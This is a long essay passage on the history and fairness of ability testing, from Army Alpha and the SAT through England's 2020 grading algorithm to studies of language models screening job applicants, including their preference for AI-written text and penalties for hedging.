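The army tests and their scores came into civilian use almost as soon as the war ended. *Mental Tests In Industry* (Yerkes, 1919) presented the army's methods to mining engineers. That October, five examiners at Ohio State University gave Alpha to about 6,000 students in eight hours. *Intellectual and Educational Status of the Medical Profession* (Cobb and Yerkes, 1921) used army doctors' scores to assess American medicine. Schools adopted revised versions of the tests to sort pupils into ability groups. Reusing the tests was much easier than replacing them because they were already printed and cost almost nothing per person.

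Brigham's book used the scores in the way furthest from their original purpose. He estimated the percentages of "Nordic", "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" blood in each European country, admitting that he did so "as a novice in the field of anthropology". He then compared the scores of the resulting groups. He concluded that Nordics were intellectually superior, that recent immigration was lowering American intelligence, and that intermarriage with Black Americans would lower it further. Yerkes wrote in the foreword that the book offered "not theories or opinions but facts".

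Brigham cited the commissions, the ranks and the commanders' lists of best and poorest privates as proof that the tests measured intelligence. These were evidence about who did well in an American army camp, but he used them to support a claim about the inborn ability of nations, which nobody had checked against any outcome.

He defended the leap by arguing that mistakes in grading individuals should even out in a large group, and that there was no reason to expect more of them among recruits born in Russia than among those born in Sweden. Averaging does remove random mistakes, but it doesn't remove measurement bias. An error that pushes every group member's score in the same direction remains in the average, and a larger sample only makes that average look more certain.

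Critics objected at the time. In a passage reproduced in Facing History's *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores*, the journalist Walter Lippmann wrote that the belief that hereditary endowment could be measured was "planted by the will to believe", and the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois attacked the use of tests to declare Black people inferior. The New York City Civil Rights History Project's *Army Beta Test and Results* describes how the educator Horace Mann Bond attributed the gaps in scores to differences in schooling.

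Historians disagree about how much the scores influenced the Immigration Act of 1924. In 1921 Congress had capped immigration from each European country at 3% of the people born there who were living in the United States in 1910. Brigham complained that this let in too few Nordics. The 1924 act cut the share to 2% and moved the base year back to 1890, before most southern and eastern European immigrants had arrived. SPSP, an American society of social psychologists, writes that the army tests gave the campaign for quotas "powerful impetus". Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein disputed this in 1983, because the tests came up only once in more than 600 pages of floor debate. Hostility to these immigrants was also much older than the tests. Congress would probably have passed something similar without the scores, though they may have made the policy more respectable.

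### The SAT and the retraction

By then the College Board, an association that ran entrance examinations for American colleges, had asked Brigham to develop a test of general aptitude. About 8,000 students took the resulting test, the first SAT, in June 1926. Four of its nine parts (arithmetic problems, antonyms, number series and analogies) used the same kinds of question as Alpha. The SAT at least had its own criterion, because the College Board could compare scores with later college grades. That comparison could show whether the test predicted success at the colleges as they were, but not whether those colleges were teaching or rewarding the right things.

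In 1930 Brigham withdrew the argument of his book. In *Intelligence Tests of Immigrant Groups*, an article in the *Psychological Review*, he called his own study "without foundation". He gave two reasons, the first of them technical. The parts of a test can be added into one meaningful score only if they measure the same thing, and newer research suggested that the parts of Alpha did not. Two men could then get the same total, one through vocabulary and the other through arithmetic, and the gap between two groups would depend on how many points the test-makers had happened to give each part. Merging Alpha with Beta made this worse. The psychologists had used the scores of 1,047 men who took both tests, all born in English-speaking countries, to work out how to convert the scores, and Brigham had then applied the conversion to Poles and Italians.

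His second reason was that a test in English could fairly compare only people who had had equal opportunities to learn English. This objection did not depend on the first, and his critics had made a similar one seven years earlier.

Brigham's retraction was unusually frank, but it could correct only his book. The quota system stayed in force until Congress abolished it in 1965. Changing it required a vote, and by 1930 its supporters had plenty of arguments that didn't depend on army scores. Schools that sorted children using tests descended from Army Alpha had arranged their timetables and teachers around the groups. The law did not then require schools to show that a test was valid for its new use, although American courts later required something similar of employers whose tests excluded one group more than another. Use of the SAT kept growing, and in 1942 the College Board dropped its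 old essay examinations, which left colleges with fewer ways to notice applicants whom the SAT had missed.

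## England's school grades set by algorithm in 2020

In August 2020, England abandoned an algorithm for grading school leavers four days after they got their results, whereas the US Congress took decades to undo its immigration quotas. The algorithm was a set of statistical formulas, not an AI system, but its grades determined who went to which university.

### Estimates and rankings in place of exams

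English students take A levels at about 18, usually in three subjects, with grades from A* down to E. Universities make most of their offers conditional on these grades, so a student can lose a place by falling one grade short.

On March 18, 2020, with Covid-19 spreading, ministers cancelled that summer's exams. The Department for Education (2025) told the UK's Covid inquiry that it had found no document setting out exactly how they reached this decision. England's exam regulator, Ofqual (2020), told members of Parliament that it had advised holding socially distanced exams as the best way to get valid grades. Instead, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed it to arrange calculated grades. These were to start from schools' judgments, be standardized across schools, and have a distribution similar to that of earlier years' grades.

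For each subject, schools sent in the grade each student would most likely have got and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual wanted the ranking because teachers are better at judging which of two students is stronger than at predicting what grade each will get.

In a public consultation, 89% of respondents agreed with the aims of adjusting schools' grades to a common standard. Ofqual later wrote that all the teaching unions had supported the approach, but the Department for Education puts agreement among unions and other teachers' groups at 45%. None of these people had seen the finished formula. The UK's regulators held back full details of their methods until results day, partly because they worried about the effect on schools' estimates, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021).

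### How the model turned a ranking into grades

The model treated each subject at each school separately. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) works through an example with 35 students.

The calculation starts with the school's results from the previous three years, when 6 of its 89 students in the subject (6.7%) earned an A*.

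The model then adjusts for how strong this year's students are. Ofqual sorted students nationally into ten bands by their results in GCSEs, the exams they had taken at 16, and calculated what share of each band got each A-level grade. In the example, 36.1% of the top band got an A*, against 9.2% of the second band and 0.5% of the fifth. At these national rates, the model predicts A*s for 5.2% of the school's earlier students and 6.5% of its current ones. The current students look slightly stronger, so the model raises the school's share of A*s.

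Call the school's past share *c*, the two predictions *p* (earlier students) and *q* (current students), and the proportion of students with GCSE records *r*, which is 0.89 here. The school's new share of A*s is then:

*c* + *r*(*q* − *p*) = 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9%

The model then assigns grades by rank. Since 7.9% of 35 students is about 2.8, the top three students get an A*, and the model works down the list in the same way for the other grades. This step does not use the grades teachers proposed. Finally, the model put students from all schools on one national scale and shifted the grade boundaries to match a national prediction, which changed the grades of some students near a boundary.

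Percentages mean little in a class of four, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight when classes were small. It took the harmonic mean of the current class size and the number of past students, an average that stays close to the smaller number. If this mean was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. Above 15, the model alone set the distribution, and in between Ofqual blended the two. For example, a class of 8 at a school with 24 past students has a harmonic mean of 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30% and the model for 70%.

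### A strong student at a school without top grades

Suppose Maya is the best of 25 students in a chemistry class. None of the school's 75 chemistry students in the past three years got an A*. Those students were all in the fifth GCSE band, as are Maya's 24 classmates, but Maya is in the top band. Everyone has GCSE records, so *r* is 1.

At the national rates above, the model predicts A*s for 0.5% of the earlier students. For the current class it predicts (24 × 0.5 + 36.1) / 25, or 1.9%. The school's past share of A*s is zero, so its new share is 0 + (1.9 − 0.5), or 1.4%.

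In a class of 25, one student is 4%, and under Ofqual's rounding rule the top student gets an A* only if the class's A* share is at least half that, 2%. Maya's class falls short, so she gets an A, however sure her teachers are that she would have earned an A*. A different class size wouldn't help, as long as the class was large enough for the model to apply in full, because she always needs half a student's worth of A* and her own GCSE record adds only a little over a third. The final national step could still have raised her grade if it had lowered the A* boundary far enough, but that depended on national totals and not on her chemistry.

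A candidate under China's regional quotas could at least write an essay. Maya had no way to show what she could do.

Ofqual knew about this problem. In a statement to MPs, it estimated that the problem affected about 0.2% of grades, or about 1,400 if the figure refers to A levels. Ofqual couldn't tell in advance which of these grades were wrong, so it relied on appeals to correct them. However, ministers had asked for an appeals process that checked whether the calculation used the right data and applied the method correctly, and the calculation of Maya's grade did both.

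### Results day and the reversal

Students got their A-level grades on August 13. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) covers 718,276 of those grades. The model lowered 39.1% of them from the teachers' estimates, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most of the cuts were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more.

| Type of school | Grades lowered | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020, from the model | A or A* in 2020, after the reversal |
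|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 33.8% | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Academy (state-funded, outside local council control) | 39.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% |
| Comprehensive (state, open to all abilities) | 41.2% | 19.5% | 22.1% | 32.7% |
| Sixth-form college (state, ages 16 to 18) | 39.8% | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| Further education college (mainly vocational) | 45.6% | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% |
| All | 39.1% | 25.2% | 27.6% | 38.1% |

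Under the model, private schools' share of top grades rose by more than five percentage points, while that of sixth-form colleges hardly changed. An important reason is that about 8% of private-school entries were in classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges. The high figure for further education colleges probably arose because their estimates had risen furthest above their past results.

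Scotland had a similar row over its results a week earlier. EdCentral reports that Helen MacNamara, then a senior Cabinet Office official, told the Covid inquiry she "could not believe" the same thing had happened in England. On August 17, Ofqual told exam boards to reissue the grades and give each student the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's, according to its report *Grading gaps in summer 2020*.

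The reversal raised the share of grades at A or A* to 12.9 percentage points above its 2019 level, compared with 2.4 points under the model. The rise was 22.1 points in music and 9.0 in mathematics, so equally able students could gain more or less depending on their subject.

### Ofqual's defense

Ofqual had good reason to adjust the teachers' estimates. The estimates would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year, when the share of grades at A or above had changed by only about one percentage point the year before. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a "good day". Some schools were also more generous than others. Some that normally had a full range of grades submitted nothing below an A, and without an adjustment their students would have received higher grades than equally good students with stricter teachers.

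Ofqual's evidence that the model was accurate is weaker. Ofqual tested the model by predicting the 2019 results and comparing the predictions with real exam grades. Excluding schools with fewer than ten students in a subject, the predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. By comparison, giving every student in the country a B would have been within one grade about 68% of the time. The tests also assumed that schools had ranked their students correctly, so the real error in 2020 was probably larger. Ofqual points out that ordinary marking is unreliable too, and that the model gave exactly the right grade about as often as examiners agree with the senior examiner's grade, which is a fair comparison if the rankings are perfect.

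Many critics thought the model was biased against poorer students. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reports that the share of poorer students with a C or above fell by 10.42 percentage points from the teachers' estimates, compared with 8.34 for better-off students. But at A and A*, better-off students lost more, according to Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020). Ofqual found that the gaps between groups had not widened since 2018 and 2019, and its later research, summarized in *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020), reached the same conclusion. This is decent evidence that the model did not add a new bias against whole groups. But any unfairness already in the earlier results would have carried over, and group averages can stay the same while individual students like Maya get the wrong grade.

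The day after the results, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) asked for an independent review of the models used across the UK. The Office for Statistics Regulation published one in March 2021, which found that all four UK nations had tried similar models and withdrawn them. It credited the regulators with integrity but criticized them for not fully explaining the models' limits. They had also done little human checking of individual results before release, although large gaps between teachers' grades and the model's were predictable. In England, checking the 25,000 or so largest cuts would have been a big job but feasible, though it would have missed Maya, who lost only one grade.

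Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, went further than the reviewers, telling MPs that the "fundamental mistake" was to believe that the public would ever accept such a system, BBC News reported in *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support*. Taylor also argued that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, because students never had the chance to prove themselves in a fair test. This argument is persuasive about public acceptance, but assessing unusual students more carefully could still have reduced mistakes.

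Nobody can know how many of the lowered grades were wrong, because there were no exam results to check them against. So the reversal does not show that the teachers were more accurate than the model, and the teachers' national totals were clearly further from those of a normal year.

### Why students could contest their grades so fast

In an ordinary year, a student who gets a B instead of an A has usually just had a disappointing exam. In 2020, a student given a B by Ofqual's model could point to the A their school had formally submitted. The teachers' grades were too generous to prove that any particular B was wrong, but they let students see exactly how far the model had lowered their results, and the school had the standing to take their side.

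More than 270,000 A-level students got their results on the same day, so they could compare grades with classmates and students at other schools, and reporters could quickly find striking cases. Ofqual also published its formulas that day, so outsiders could see why a school's history mattered so much. Private warnings had achieved much less. Jon Coles, who led a large group of schools, told the Covid inquiry that he had warned Williamson before the results of "serious unfairness" to hundreds of thousands of young people. Tes reports that Williamson did not recall the reply Coles attributed to him, but blamed "groupthink" across the UK.

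A single government could reverse the algorithm's grades because it had set the policy, every exam board answered to its regulator, and raising one student's grade didn't require lowering another's. University places were more limited than grades, so part of the burden fell on universities and on the next year's applicants, who had to compete with students holding inflated grades.

Protests of this kind expose only grades that are too low. Students in small classes who had kept generous grades had no reason to complain, and the government settled the dispute by grading everyone else as generously.

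### Ratings that arrive privately, one at a time

AI ratings of job applicants seldom meet these conditions. Rejected applicants may never learn their scores, and they rarely have a second rating of the same application to compare them with. An outsider can't tell whether an applicant was rejected because the score was wrong or because the other applicants were stronger.

Rejections also come on different days from different employers. If AI evaluators wrongly marked down two in five applicants at a thousand companies over a year, the errors would be as widespread as the cuts of 2020, but each applicant would see only an ordinary rejection. If many of those companies used the same model, it could wrongly mark down the same person in application after application, which could look like a run of bad luck.

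Undoing the damage would also be harder. Ofqual could give every student the higher of two grades, but no single authority could tell a thousand companies to reissue their decisions, and an employer that had already filled its only vacancy couldn't hire a second person.

Human interviewers' decisions are just as private and scattered, though their mistakes vary more between interviewers. AI evaluators are easier to test, because an auditor can submit altered applications, as Castleman and colleagues did, and find an error before anybody complains. This requires access to the evaluator, which the people it rates normally don't have.

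Some uses of AI come closer to the conditions of 2020. If a government recruits once a year with a single AI evaluator and tells all candidates their scores, the candidates share a results day and have one authority to complain to. To give them a second grade as well, the government would need examiners to mark at least a random sample of applications without seeing the AI's scores, because a human reviewer who starts from the AI's score may repeat its mistakes.

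## What language models reward when they screen job applicants

Many audits that submit altered applications to AI evaluators have looked for discrimination by race or sex. Newer ones have found that the evaluators favor text written by a language model, confident speech, and candidates who charge the expected price. Nobody seems to have chosen these preferences, and employers who use the models have no easy way to notice them. By contrast, China's emperors deliberately adopted Zhu Xi's commentaries as the standard for civil service exams and could have replaced them.

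### A model's own writing against a person's

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started from 2,245 résumés in 24 occupations, written by job seekers on the résumé-building site LiveCareer before language models came into wide use. They removed the short summary from each résumé and had a model write a new one based on the rest. The new summary had to be 32 to 84 words long, the range of the middle half of the human ones, so that it wouldn't be chosen just for being longer. The same model then compared the two summaries, shown in random order without the rest of the résumé or any job description, and picked the one it judged stronger.

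The nine models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo; three sizes of Meta's LLaMA; and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5-72B and Mistral-7B. All date from 2023 or 2024 and are now several generations old.

The study measures self-preference as a gap. If a model picks its own summary with probability *p*, the gap is *p* − (1 − *p*). Before any allowance for quality, eight of the nine models had gaps of between 26 and 98 percentage points. After adjustment, the larger models had gaps of 67 to 82 points, Mistral-7B had 28, and the smallest LLaMA showed no self-preference. A gap of 82 points means that the model picked its own summary about 91% of the time, not 82%. (In a conference abstract of October 2025, Xu and colleagues had given an earlier range of 68% to 92%.)

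The adjustment matters because a model might pick its own summaries simply because they are better. Xu and colleagues first used a regression that adjusted for measurable features such as length, tone, long words, pronouns and overlap with the rest of the résumé. These features describe style more than quality, so the regression could miss some real differences in quality. As a second check, nine people from an online panel each compared 30 pairs of human and AI summaries without knowing which was which. Even where these judges thought the human summary was better, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B still favored their own. This check is more convincing than the regression, though it is small.

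Most of the large gap probably reflects a general preference for AI-written text rather than self-preference. Each model chose between a person's summary and its own, never between a person's and another model's, so either preference would produce the same result. When the models compared their own summaries with those of other models, the adjusted gaps were much smaller. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own by 15.5 points over LLaMA's and by 12 over GPT-4o's, LLaMA showed little preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2025), which Pagan and colleagues cite, likewise found that language models rate AI-written text above human text in several kinds of decision.

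Some of the preference may still depend on authorship. Xu and colleagues cite Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who found that the models best at recognizing their own text also favored it most. Pagan's group describes experiments by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which a label naming the supposed author shifted models' preferences by up to 50%, regardless of who had written the text. Both Claude and Gemini favored text labeled as Claude's.

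Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists to estimate how the preference might affect hiring. In each simulation, a model chose four résumés from a pool of ten, which contained a human-written and an AI-written version for each of five candidates. They ran 30 simulations for each of the 24 occupations. The AI-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest advantage in fields like sales and accounting and the smallest in fields like agriculture. At 60%, about 2.5 of the four places go to AI-written versions and about 1.5 to human-written ones. The advantage would probably be smaller in a real pool, because real applicants differ in more than their summaries.

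Xu and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first told the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé and to consider only the quality of the content. The second took a majority vote among the evaluator and two small LLaMA models that showed little or no self-preference.

| Evaluator | Self-preference over human text, in points | With the instruction | With the vote |
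|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The vote cut the gap by more than half for all three models, while the instruction did so only for LLaMA. But much of the vote's improvement could be noise. If the two small models had voted at random, they would have disagreed half the time, leaving the large model to decide, and agreed the other half, making the result random. That alone would have halved the gap, taking GPT-4o from 82 points to 41. Random votes treat human and AI text more equally but don't help find better candidates, so an employer who adopted the vote would need to check that the panel could still tell a good applicant from a poor one.

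### Newer models, with the CV attached

Many applicants now use AI, so which writing tool they choose may matter more than whether they use one. Pagan and colleagues tested this in an audit published in November 2026. Eleven models each wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, producing 5,500 letters. Nine of the models are hosted by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek, and the other two are small enough to run on a laptop. The nine hosted models then scored every candidate from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone, and both together. They repeated this four times, for a total of 414,000 evaluations.

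When evaluators saw only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters did best, scoring 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, while those of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the laptop models, scored 0.53 below. Once evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage any model had fell to 0.12 points. By comparison, the stronger half of the candidates scored 2.25 points more than the weaker half on their CVs alone.

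Self-preference was small too. With the CV attached, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated its own letters 0.22 points above average, GPT-5-mini rated its own 0.19 above, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no self-preference (−0.001). The two larger figures are partly due to letters that evaluators in general liked. Averaged over all nine evaluators, DeepSeek V4 Flash's letters received an extra 0.10 points and GPT-5-mini's an extra 0.12, so self-preference accounts for only about 0.12 and 0.07 points.

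Small differences can still decide who gets through when candidates are close together. Pagan's group ranked the 50 candidates for each job by an evaluator's CV-only scores, gave the top 25 letters from one model and the bottom 25 letters from another, and counted how many changed places. In the worst pairing, where the strong candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, an average of 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates lost their places because of the mismatch. Another two or so would have lost their places anyway, because adding letters shifts scores even when everyone uses the same writing model. For two of the evaluators, about 3.2 strong candidates lost their places because of the worst mismatch.

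The two laptop models did worst, and Pagan and colleagues use them to represent applicants who can't pay for AI. That choice may overstate the disadvantage of having little money, since these applicants could also use a free chatbot on the web.

A few stylistic cues explain most of the preference. Pagan's group measured 20 features of the letters, including length, readability, emotional tone and similarity to the job advertisement. When scoring the letter alone, all nine evaluators rewarded similarity to the advertisement. On average, they rewarded it nearly three times as strongly as readability, the next most rewarded feature. GPT-4o-mini's letters followed the advertisement most closely, which helps explain why this older model outscored newer ones until the CV was added. Evaluators also rewarded both long words and readability, a combination that almost none of the writers produced.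 Together, the features explained the scores almost exactly as well as knowing which model had written each letter.

This makes the bias easier to find and correct than if it depended on a hidden signature. It is still measurement bias, because all eleven letters for a candidate drew on the same CV, so a letter that echoed the advertisement more closely did not describe a better candidate.

The effects are much smaller than in Xu's experiment partly because the two studies measured preference differently. Xu's models had to choose between two paragraphs and could not call them equal. A model that rated its own paragraph a tenth of a point higher every time would choose it every time, giving a gap of 100 points, whereas a score would show how slight the preference was. Pagan's evaluators could also see a CV, which supplied most of the useful information about the candidate. Pagan's comparisons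 were also only between AI letters, where Xu had found much smaller gaps too. The models were newer as well, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the improvement is due to them.

Pagan's audit therefore can't show how newer evaluators would treat an applicant who writes without AI. Pagan and colleagues expect such an applicant to be at a considerably larger disadvantage, but they base this on the earlier studies by Xu's and Laurito's groups.

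### Low rates, missing records and cautious speech

An evaluator's values can also affect how much weight it gives to facts about a candidate. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, estimated these weights for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, and built 10,800 artificial profiles of software developers, one for each combination of the trait values they studied. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and had the model rate all 172,800 pairs on a ten-point scale. Because the traits varied independently, comparing average scores shows how much each trait affected the score.

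Most of the weights look sensible. A candidate with too little experience scored 2.25 points lower than an ideal candidate, and one with quite different technical skills scored 0.7 points lower. A female or Arabic-sounding first name made almost no difference on average.

The model's treatment of price is harder to defend. The client was offering €400 a day, and the model took off between 0.3 and 0.6 points for asking either more or less. One of its explanations was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", even though the profile stated how many years of experience the candidate had. Some clients would share this suspicion, but others would gladly hire a developer with nine years' experience for €300 a day and might never see that profile. Hoffmann and colleagues propose giving the same profiles to human recruiters, which would show whether the model's weights match theirs. Testing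 whether either set of weights is right would require comparing it with an outcome such as completed projects.

Candidates with no record on the platform lost 1.2 points, and a single completed project cut that penalty by about half. A client may reasonably prefer someone with a record. But if many clients relied on the model, newcomers would struggle to get the first project they need to reduce the penalty, which is another case of the selective labels problem.

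The weights also differed slightly by group. Candidates with Arabic-sounding names lost an extra 0.07 points for having no platform record, but lost 0.07 points less for lacking experience. An audit that compared only average scores would have missed these differences. In a preliminary test where the model ranked profiles side by side, gender, ethnicity and education counted for more. An employer who tests a model by having it score candidates one at a time therefore won't learn exactly how it weighs these traits when it ranks candidates.

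Language models can score job applicants lower for hedging. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two answers to each of 100 interview questions. Both had the same content, but one used hedges such as "I think", "perhaps" and "it seems". Seven language models, smaller than the leading ones of the time, scored the answers on a five-point scale. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, about 20% less. The larger Llama model credited 2 of 11 hedged interviews with at least a basic technical understanding, compared with 7 of 11 confident ones.

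Kharchenko and colleagues warn that penalizing hedging could discriminate against women, who hedge more. In the interview study they cite, though, women used 22.1 hedges per thousand words and men 20.3, so the penalty would mostly fall on people who hedge a lot, whatever their sex. Human interviewers also often read hedging as uncertainty, and the models may have learned to do the same from human-written text.

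Penalizing hedging is counterproductive for some jobs. A safety inspector who says "I think this weld is sound" when unsure is more useful than one who sounds certain about everything. The answers in Kharchenko's test were written so that hedging would not suggest missing knowledge, which isolates bias. In a real interview, though, hedging sometimes does reveal a gap. An evaluator needs to check whether a candidate is confident about the right things by asking questions with known answers rather than by judging tone.

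### When every employer gets the same answer

Pagan's nine evaluators differed over letters but ranked the candidates in nearly the same order. The rank correlation between their orderings averaged about 0.91, where 1 would mean identical orderings. They could all have been detecting real qualifications or making the same mistakes.

A test on real applicants gives some support to both interpretations. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, the hiring-software company Eightfold tested nine language models on roughly 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs. The models scored candidates who had won an on-site interview, an offer or the job above those who had not 74% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Eightfold sells a competing model, which reached 85%, so it had no reason to overstate the language models' accuracy. However, the test measured agreement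 with employers' decisions, not how well anyone did the work.

Each language model still got about a quarter of those comparisons wrong. If models also order candidates nearly the same way, they must get mostly the same comparisons wrong. This inference combines two studies with different applicants, and Pagan's pools mixed strong and weaker candidates by design, which makes it easier for models to agree. Real applicants mostly apply for jobs they think they can get, so models would probably agree less about them.

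*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* provides more direct evidence, covering more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random mistakes would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. An employer who switches to another company's model may therefore still get many of the same errors.

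To illustrate the effect on applicants, suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply for similar jobs at ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 30% of these applicants.

| How the ten employers decide | Wrongly rejected by each employer | Rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent evaluators | 300 | Almost nobody |
| One shared AI evaluator | 300 | 300 |
| One shared AI evaluator, but each employer gives a random tenth of applications to its own independent examiner | 300 | About 145 |

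With independent evaluators, the chance that all ten employers wrongly reject a qualified applicant is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. With a shared evaluator that gives the same verdict every time, it is 30%. No employer would notice the difference from its own records, because its error rate is the same in both cases. Employers also lose under a shared evaluator, because all ten compete for the same 700 people and reject 300 others who could do the work.

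In the third row, a person rejected by the AI evaluator still has a small chance at each employer of reaching an examiner who accepts seven in ten. This lowers the chance of rejection at one employer from 100% to 93%, and the chance of rejection at all ten to about 48% (0.93^10). So a modest amount of independent judgment gets about half of those shut out accepted by at least one employer, even though the examiners in the example are no more accurate than the AI. This works only if the examiners don't see the AI's score first.

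The example exaggerates both the agreement among models and the independence of human recruiters. Ten different models would not agree perfectly, and even one model can give different answers for different job descriptions. Many recruiters share the same prejudices about names and universities. Employers can also adapt. Xu and colleagues cite Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), who show that choosing strategically whom to interview can reduce the inefficiency and increase the total number of hires. An employer who knows that nine rivals are pursuing the same top candidates has good reason to interview people further down the list.

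### When a good application costs nothing to write

Human and AI evaluators both depend on the application containing some information about the applicant. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can be informative because it takes effort. If good workers find it easier than poor ones to produce a careful application, more of them will do so, and employers can learn something from the care taken. With a language model, producing a careful application takes almost no effort.

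Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this in *Making Talk Cheap* using data from Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for short coding jobs by sending a price and a written proposal. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on the proposal. Before language models were widely used, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, a considerable advantage when most bids were between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully.

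In April 2023 the platform introduced an AI tool for writing proposals. Among proposals written with it, the more tailored ones took *less* effort on average. After language models spread, employers became much less willing to pay for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the people they hired would finish the job.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In their simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Reputation and other visible traits couldn't replace the lost information, because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Better workers also tended to need higher pay, so employers hired them less often when they had little to compare except price. Average wages fell by 5%, but employers lost almost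 nothing because lower pay made up for weaker hires. This suggests that employers would have little incentive to restore the information.

These hiring figures are simulated, not observed, using a model fitted to data from before the change. The simulation also gives employers no new way to test applicants, and employers in other markets see more than a short proposal. The finding that tailoring stopped predicting success is firmer because it comes from data on actual jobs.

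AI writing help also benefits skilled applicants who write poorly, such as good programmers who used to lose jobs because of their poor English. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and colleagues (2025) in which software that helped people write their résumés improved the writing and increased hiring. The gain may shrink once everybody has the same help. Pagan's group cites a study by Wiles and Horton (2025) in which giving generative AI to both employers and workers produced more applications but no better matches.

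An AI evaluator can add to the problem by continuing to reward a signal that has lost its meaning. Pagan's evaluators most rewarded similarity to the job advertisement, which is close to what Galdin and Silbert measured as tailoring. A closely tailored letter used to suggest that the applicant had read the advertisement and put effort into the reply, but now it may show only which writing tool they used. An employer who wants evidence that is harder to generate can ask applicants to answer questions live, and AI interviewers may make that affordable even for a very large pool.

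## Field trials of AI interviewers and of AI scoring of leaders

In spring 2025 PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits staff for large companies, used an AI to conduct live job interviews in the Philippines. Applicants were randomly assigned to the AI or a human recruiter, so the results are the strongest evidence yet in favor of AI evaluators. However, the AI only asked the questions, and people judged the applicants. Two other studies compare AI and human scores for technology workers and company leaders.

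### An AI interviewer for call-center jobs

The applicants wanted entry-level customer service jobs that paid about $280 to $435 a month. PSG received 70,884 applications and found 67,056 of them eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two. Human and AI interviewers used the same guide, which listed up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. After an interview of 10 to 20 minutes, applicants took a half-hour test of English and reasoning. A human recruiter then reviewed the recording, transcript and test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

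Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026) reports that applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. The detailed figures are in an earlier version of the paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025).

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
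| Still had the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

Chance alone would very rarely produce differences this large. They also surprised PSG's recruiters, of whom 61% had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse and only 13% had expected better retention.

The retention figure is easy to misread. Among people who started work, 82% stayed for a month whichever interviewer they'd had. The AI's interviews led to more offers, and more of the people who accepted went on to complete training and start the job (73% against 69%), but those who started did not stay longer. (Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a 6% advantage in staying among people who had started, but in the 2025 paper that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer.)

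PSG would have got about two-thirds of the increase in retained workers by making 12% more offers at its usual success rate. The result is still good, because if recruiters had merely lowered their standards, the extra recruits should have dropped out more often, and they didn't. The 2026 version adds that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

When applicants could choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Chicago Booth suggests they found it fairer, more standardized or more convenient. The procedure may also have influenced their choice, because anyone who didn't choose in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and asked for a decision. Applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores than those who chose a person, so an employer who lets applicants choose can't judge the AI by comparing the two groups.

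Applicants gave AI and human interviews similar ratings overall, though they found the AI less natural. About 3.3% reported gender discrimination after an AI interview, compared with 6.0% after a human one, but only 14% of the people PSG surveyed completed the questionnaire. About 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical faults.

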